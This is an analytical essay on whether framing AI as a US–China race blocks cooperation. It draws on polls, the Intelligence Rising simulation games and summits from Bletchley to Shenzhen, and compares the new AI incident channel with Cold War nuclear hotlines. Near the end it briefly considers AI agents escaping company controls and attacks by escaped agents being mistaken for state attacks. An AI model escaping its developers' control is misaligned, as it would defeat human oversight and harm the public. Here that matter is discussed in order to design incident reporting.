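Americans can want strict AI rules at home and still distrust Beijing, so polls about slowing down AI are weak evidence of whether they want to work with China. In an AI Policy Institute poll reported by Time, 63% of voters thought it should be illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China. Change Research found in 2025 that a majority wanted stricter AI rules even if they made American companies less competitive, and a majority also wanted to slow China's AI development.

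Distrust is strongest over agreements. America's New Majority Project found that 74% of Americans didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international limits on AI, including 66% of Democrats. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that only 5% expected AI to have a positive effect on relations between the US and China. These views would make binding limits hard to defend to voters without convincing checks. They are less of an obstacle to talks or incident warnings, which work even between governments that distrust each other.

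In RAND's survey, people who knew more about AI thought American leadership was more important, but they were no more worried about Chinese leadership than other people were. RAND concludes that the worry comes from people's views of China in general, not from fears about AI. If so, changing how politicians talk about AI would have a limited effect on that worry.

### Opinion in China and other countries

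Much less is known about whether people outside the United States want their governments to race or cooperate. Dahlkamp (2026), in *People around the world see a winner on AI*, reports on a Politico poll in which people in important US-allied countries increasingly considered China the leader in AI. This belief could affect whose technology they buy, but someone who thinks China is winning may want to join it, compete with it or stay out of the contest.

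The Jamestown Foundation describes a survey of students in China, who were overwhelmingly optimistic about AI. 31% of them thought the government should regulate it, and only 6% thought it should not. But supporting domestic regulation is different from supporting an agreement with Washington, and comparable Chinese polls about racing or cooperating are hard to find. Such polls would also be hard to interpret, because the Chinese government officially favors international cooperation on AI. A respondent who agrees might be expressing an opinion or just repeating the official position.

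### Simulation games

Unlike polls of what people say they want, simulation games require people to make decisions. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024 for a total of almost 200 hours. Players took the roles of the American and Chinese governments and of companies such as Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent, all trying to develop AI powerful enough to transform society.

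In the simulation games, the companies usually began by racing each other. They emphasized safety when they spoke to governments but often neglected it in their own decisions. Players then tended to split into national blocs, with American companies siding with the American government and Chinese companies with the Chinese government. In many games, the losing bloc used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Players very often stole each other's model weights and research secrets.

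Cooperation was difficult and usually happened only when a government imposed it by nationalizing companies or forming partnerships with them. Even when players agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they found it hard to trust each other, and deception was common. Yet good outcomes almost always required coordination. The blocs often reached transformative AI at the same time, so players gained less from racing than they had expected.

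The game's organizers came to think that a good outcome often depends on an agreement in which each side guarantees the other's autonomy. They also grew more willing to accept a Chinese victory if such an agreement protected Western states. In the mathematical model of an AI race, such a guarantee would make both sides more careful, because each would have less to fear from the other's victory. But a government would have to believe the guarantee, and a superintelligent AI could make it very easy to break.

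These games are weak evidence about what real governments would do. The rules put the players in a race from the start, so the game can't show whether a race would have developed without those rules. The game's designers also wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, which may have affected which events they included. The findings come from the recollections of the three lead facilitators, who were interviewed by an outside expert, and disasters are easier to recall than uneventful sessions in which players behaved sensibly.

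The players also differed from the leaders they represented. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even Americans found it hard to switch quickly between playing presidents of different parties. Playing a member of China's Politburo convincingly is surely harder. Players can also start a war with little at stake for themselves, and without generals objecting or voters holding them to account.

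The games are better for finding possibilities that planners have missed, such as a losing side's temptation to attack. They could also be used to test the effects of framing. Researchers could run the same game many times, tell a random half of the groups that they are in a race and the rest that they share a dangerous technology, and count the agreements each half makes and keeps.

### From the public to officials

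Public opinion is a poor guide to what American leaders will do about AI. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but President Trump has resisted slowing it down because he fears that China will gain an advantage. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% disapprove of his handling of AI. Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reports that 71% of voters surveyed in September preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. But people choose a candidate for many reasons, and a president can ignore majority opinion on an issue that few voters put first.

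If the race frame reduces cooperation, it probably does so mainly through officials, advisers and lobbyists rather than voters. Officials may be harder to persuade than the public because they know more about China and have already heard the arguments, or easier to persuade because their careers and budgets may depend on China being seen as a threat. Coppock and colleagues found that opinion articles changed the views of policy professionals as well as the public.

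A more informative experiment would recruit congressional staff, defense officials and diplomats, and ideally policy advisers in China. Everyone would read the same facts about a new model from the rival country, including what it can do and how far ahead or behind it is, but the wording around those facts would vary at random. One version would describe the model as a step in a race, another as an advance by a hostile civilization, and a third as a danger to both countries, while a fourth would give only the facts.

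The officials would then decide, for example, how many weeks to delay an American model for testing, whether to warn the other government about a serious flaw, or whether to support a limit on training if inspectors could check it. Researchers should also ask the officials how bad they think it would be if the rival built safe AI first and how careful they think its developers are, since these beliefs lead to less caution in the model of a race. Asking again a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

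There are few senior officials and most are busy, but asking each to judge several scenarios would make a small sample more useful. Former officials would be easier to recruit. Their answers would still be hypothetical, and some would give the answer that sounds responsible. But if the race version made experienced officials less willing to send a warning, even when sending it would not disadvantage them, that would be much better evidence of harm than a three-point change among the general public. If it made no difference, critics of the race frame would have to explain how it causes harm.

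## What US–China diplomacy from 2023 to 2026 shows

The conduct of senior American and Chinese officials since 2023 is some evidence of how framing AI as a race affects them, though no experiment has yet tested this on senior officials. Officials from the two countries kept meeting while their leaders described AI as a race, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. None of their agreements on AI is a treaty or limits what either country may build.

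| Meeting | What the two countries agreed on AI | Form of the commitment | How American leaders described the rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Advanced AI could do catastrophic harm | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU | Democracies against autocracies |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing beyond the talks themselves | None | Democracies against autocracies |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | A sentence in both governments' summaries | Competition that must not become conflict |
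| Paris, February 2025 | Nothing: China signed the summit's statement and the United States refused | None | A race, with warnings about authoritarian partners |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To hold talks on AI | China's account only | "Strategic stability", and a race |
| Washington, September 2026 | Regular talks and a channel for AI incidents | Matching statements, no published rules | Friendship, and a race |
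| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should take part in major military decisions | An American official's account | Friendship, and a lead to defend |

### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

Britain held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then the prime minister, invited China despite objections from some members of his party. The United States and China both signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Two weeks before the summit, the United States had tightened its chip controls, and the next day China had launched its Global AI Governance Initiative, in which it objected to countries using "unilateral coercive measures" to hold back AI elsewhere.

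China joined in the warning at Bletchley. On the second day, the United States, Britain and a small group of mostly allied governments agreed with leading companies on government testing of new models, but China took no part in that agreement.

Later that month Biden and Xi met in California and agreed that their governments would hold talks on the risks of AI. The same evening Biden told reporters that he still considered Xi a dictator. China's foreign ministry called the remark "extremely wrong", but the talks went ahead in Geneva the following May. At the talks, the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions. The same day, the Biden administration announced higher tariffs on Chinese goods, including semiconductors. The two sides issued no joint statement, and no second round followed while Biden was president.

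The United States and China cooperated better at the United Nations, where each backed the other's non-binding resolution on AI in 2024. The American resolution was about safe and trustworthy systems, and the Chinese one was about helping poorer countries develop AI.

In November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had said it wanted to give that decision to a machine, so neither gave up much by agreeing. The statement also doesn't cover AI that warns of incoming missiles or recommends a response. But China had suspended nuclear arms control talks that July to protest American arms sales to Taiwan, so its agreement to any statement about nuclear weapons was a small advance. About two weeks later the United States restricted more sales of chip technology, and China banned exports to the United States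 of several metals used in chips.

### Paris and the rival plans of 2025

At the Paris summit in February 2025, China was one of about 60 signatories to a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" and warned other countries against partnerships with authoritarian regimes.

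Of all these meetings, Paris is the best evidence that the frames prevent cooperation, because Vance used the race frame in the speech where he turned away from the safety agenda. But Britain, like the United States, refused to sign the summit statement, and it gave different reasons. It said the statement was too vague about global governance and didn't address national security enough. The statement also committed its signatories to almost nothing, so little cooperation was lost.

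The two governments published rival AI plans within days of each other that July. The American plan was about winning a race, while China's Global AI Governance Action Plan called for shared standards and wider access to the technology. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

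The Chinese plan sounds much more cooperative, but it also serves China's interests. China is short of chips, so it benefits from rules that guarantee everyone access to technology, while the United States has the most chips and benefits from choosing its customers. Chinese officials would have written much the same plan whether they sincerely prefer open cooperation or prefer it only while China is behind.

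### The Beijing summit and China's partnerships

Trump and Xi agreed to a one-year trade truce in October 2025. In May 2026 Trump went to Beijing, the first visit by an American president since 2017. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers aircraft, beef, soybeans and rare earths, and calls for "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", but doesn't mention AI. A few days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

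Perhaps the Americans thought the agreement was too vague to announce, or didn't want to publicize talks with China about a technology they had promised to dominate. The talks later took place, which suggests that the Chinese account was accurate.

Trump's visit to Beijing went ahead even though other parts of the US government were treating China as an adversary at the time. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists sanctions on three Chinese firms for satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces, and a memo in which Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI.

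In July China announced AI partnerships with 28 nations. These are more about competing with Washington for influence than cooperating with it on safety. Partner countries may get useful models and training, but the partnerships can't bind American companies. They also give American officials another reason to promote their own technology abroad.

### The Washington summit

American and Chinese officials held the promised talks in September, a few days before Xi visited Washington. The talks were part of the two countries' eighth round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called them the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. Diplomats and security officials had led the Geneva talks of 2024, so the AI talks had moved to the officials who handle tariffs. U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused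 on creating a channel for AI incidents, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

After the summit, both governments announced a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which differ mainly in one term. The White House described a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council described an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". Berkowitz reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese text doesn't use it.

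For now the two texts cover the same thing, because Trump means all AI when he says "super intelligence". A later American official who used the term in its ordinary sense could argue that the channel didn't apply to an AI agent that was merely good at hacking. A list of examples would prevent this, but neither government has published one. Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The agreement is therefore more a promise to warn of incidents than a working system for doing so.

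The presidents also extended the trade truce by two months, and the two countries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs but quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who thought the emphasis on working-level contacts might make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

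Trump still framed AI as a race. He had said that beating China was the main thing that mattered in AI, and had repeatedly dismissed fears that the technology could threaten humanity. Yet he called the meeting "one of Friendship, Strength, and Success", according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that Chinese officials described the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI. The next round was due in November, but it isn't clear whether it took place.

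### Shenzhen and the new chip rule

On November 15, the US Commerce Department released its rule against renting advanced American chips to Chinese companies through data centers abroad. The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, as Morrison Foerster noted. US officials suspected Megaspeed International, which has an office in Singapore, of such rentals, according to McQue (2026) in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. The rule covers any customer whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, so a foreign subsidiary can't avoid it. The rule also makes it harder for chip factories to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted AI chip.

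BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bessent runs the Treasury, so the same department arranged the AI incident channel and helped draft the new curbs within two months. Its officials evidently saw no contradiction in doing both.

American politics probably affected the timing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Republicans had lost control of Congress that month, and lawyers expected Congress to scrutinize the administration's chip policy. Bessent said the two presidents didn't discuss the spying allegations.

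Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He then said the United States opposed regulation that would "control and stifle" it. News agencies disagree about the word he used to describe that regulation. It is "robust" in Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House pool reports, and "globalist" in Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı*, a Turkish report. Opposing "robust" regulation would mean rejecting strict rules of any kind, while opposing "globalist" regulation would mean rejecting international rules and leaving Congress free to act. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also describes him as rejecting global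 rules.

The next day Bessent announced what he considered one of the trip's main achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in several ways, with different meanings. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no major operation "should be launched without a human being involved". The last is by far the weakest, because a general could approve an attack and then let machines choose every target.

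In its summary of the meeting, China said only that AI must stay "always under human control" and did not mention major operations. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that a week after Bessent spoke, neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The 2024 Lima statement was narrower, but it is the firmer commitment because both governments published it in nearly the same words.

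Trump and Xi also signed a "peace declaration" with Russian president Vladimir Putin. It promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, and Putin said nobody would have to comply with it. Trump said separately that he and Xi agreed AI guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). As of early December, the next chance to add detail was the G20 summit in Miami, where Trump and Xi planned to meet for the fourth time that year.

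### Three hypotheses

The frames might block US–China cooperation, make no difference to it, or allow narrow steps but not binding limits.

The frames did not simply block cooperation. Biden's description of Xi as a dictator did not end the plan for talks, and Trump's promises to beat China did not prevent the incident channel. The chip controls are a harder test because they do China more damage than any speech. The two governments kept talking even though new American trade restrictions came within weeks of the Bletchley, Geneva, Lima and Shenzhen meetings. The frames may still make cooperation harder. The Geneva talks produced nothing, and the two sides spent much of them accusing each other.

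The idea that frames make no difference is harder to reject. Biden spoke of democracies and autocracies, Trump speaks of winning, and neither got binding limits. The most practical step, the incident channel, came under Trump, who talks more about a race. But Trump had also changed how he described China's leaders. In Shenzhen he called Xi "my friend", and his official statements on the 2026 summits presented China as a partner in stability. He still spoke of a race but mostly stopped speaking of a contest with autocracy. In Wendt's terms, he treated China as a rival, not an enemy. This is a single case, but it suggests that modest cooperation may depend more on how leaders see the other side than on whether they think they are competing with it.

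The meetings are weak evidence for the hypothesis that frames permit narrow steps but prevent binding limits, even though every meeting fits it. Rivals seldom accept binding limits on a valuable technology, whatever language they use, so the lack of such limits doesn't show that the frames prevented them.

China's refusal to join three-way talks on cutting nuclear arsenals can be explained without the idea of a clash between East and West. Beijing has consistently rejected the talks because its own arsenal is much smaller, The Korea Times reports. It would have the same reason to reject a freeze on computing power while it has about an eighth as much as the United States. A ceiling on the computing power used in any single training run would be easier for China to accept, because it would restrict the United States more.

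Trump's words in Shenzhen are closer to AI nationalism than to the race frame. He objected to rules that would stifle AI, and perhaps to "globalist" ones in particular, and the reported passages don't mention losing to China. This objection would remain even if China stopped competing, because someone who thinks no international body should control American AI would reject a treaty with Britain as well as one with China. The race is also part of the administration's thinking, since Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

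A better test would be to propose a limit that is easy to comply with, easy to verify and equally demanding for both countries. If an American president refused it, saying that China would win, but accepted a similar limit with allies, the likely reason would be that the president saw AI as a race with China. Nobody has yet proposed such a limit to the two governments.

### Other causes of the agreements in 2026

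The hacking ability of new models gave both governments a practical reason to talk. Bessent complained in November of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, and Chinese and American companies run software with the same flaws. Kimi K3 can't have started the process, because Moonshot released it in July, two months after the Chinese government reported the agreement to talk. But the incident channel first appeared in the September announcements, after a summer of alarming tests and several weeks of calls for stricter rules from prominent people in technology and politics. If the models' hacking ability is the main cause of the cooperation, it should deepen after the next serious attack, even if relations have worsened by then.

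The trade truce is probably at least as important. The AI talks took place within the trade negotiations, where the same officials also had to settle tariffs and rare earths. An AI channel requires little of either government and gives both presidents something to announce. George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, told Ng that the two sides might prefer to begin with something easy, such as farm trade, because AI and chip controls are so contentious. The truce now runs until January 10, 2027. If the AI channel survived a collapse of the truce, that would show that the channel doesn't depend on trade.

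Trump and Xi also put great weight on their personal relationship. Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which Ng reports he had never done for a foreign leader. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge. Their relationship is a poor basis for a safety system, since Trump will leave office in January 2029. But leaders can reach agreements with little personal warmth, as Biden and Xi did with the nuclear statement in Lima.

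All these conditions changed within about a year, along with Trump's tone toward China. Nobody can tell from seven meetings how much each contributed.

### The US–Soviet precedent

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union were more hostile to each other than the United States and China are now, yet they worked together for decades to prevent nuclear accidents. They set up a hotline in 1963, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorized incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. That agreement is the closest precedent for the AI incident channel. In 1972 they agreed on rules to keep their warships from colliding.

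The United States and China could also help each other without an agreement. In 1962 John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, described in a public speech how the United States guarded against accidental and unauthorized use of its nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would take similar precautions.

Harsh language didn't stop this work. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983, and in July 1984 the two governments agreed to improve the hotline so that it could send maps and other images. In 1985 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Trump, Xi and Putin repeated that line in Shenzhen. In *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, Croucher (2026) mocks this as recycling an old vow.

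Binding limits tended to come when leaders spoke more gently. John F. Kennedy asked Americans to reconsider their attitude to the Soviet Union in June 1963, and the two countries signed the partial test ban in August. They agreed to limit missiles in 1972, when tensions had eased. The 1987 treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles and let inspectors into both countries, followed two years of summits between Reagan and Gorbachev.

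This pattern is the best support for the view that hostile frames allow narrow steps and obstruct larger ones. But the decision to cooperate could also be what changes the language. A leader who has already decided to seek a treaty has a reason to soften the public's view of the other side first, and Kennedy was trying to get a test ban when he gave his speech. Both explanations could be true if the speech also made the treaty easier to ratify.

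### How far the comparison holds

Governments owned the nuclear weapons, so an American general knew if a bomb was missing. Private companies build most advanced AI. If an AI agent escapes a company's controls, the company will usually find out first, and it may be reluctant to report the incident for fear of lawsuits, a fall in its share price or a ban on its product. A channel between Washington and Beijing can pass on only what companies tell their governments. The agreement would be more useful if each government required its companies to report serious incidents within hours. China may find that easier to enforce because the Party has more power over business.

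AI is also harder to count than missiles. The missile limits of 1972 worked because satellites could see silos, and the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. Satellites can find a large data center too, but they can't show whether its chips are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. A finished model, unlike a missile, can also be copied onto ordinary storage devices. Inspectors checking a limit on training would probably need access to a company's computers and some of its most valuable secrets. Chips are easier to count because a few factories make all the advanced ones, and governments could track where they go. But the new American rule exists partly because the United States lost track of who was using American chips.

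Another difference from nuclear weapons is that an attack by an AI agent that has escaped control can look exactly like a deliberate attack by the country it came from, whereas nobody could mistake a nuclear explosion for a software fault. A prompt warning through an incident channel could prevent retaliation, but a government that had ordered the attack could send the same warning. The two countries would need some way to support a claim that an attack was an accident, such as sharing technical records of what the agent did or helping to shut it down.

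The US–Soviet precedent is therefore a good guide to incident warnings but not to binding limits, which would be harder to check for AI even between friendly countries. Some people would reject the precedent altogether, using Skinner's argument that the Soviet Union belonged to the Western family and China doesn't. But the United States and China set up their own presidential hotline in 1998, along with regular talks on safety at sea.

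Their record of using such links in a crisis is much worse. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American diplomats had trouble getting Chinese officials to answer their calls. In February 2023, hours after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. The Chinese government seems to refuse to talk as a form of protest, while American officials think talking matters most in a crisis. An AI agent can do a lot of damage in the hours before someone answers, so it would help if the two governments agreed in advance that their technical staff will take each other's calls regardless of what politicians are saying.
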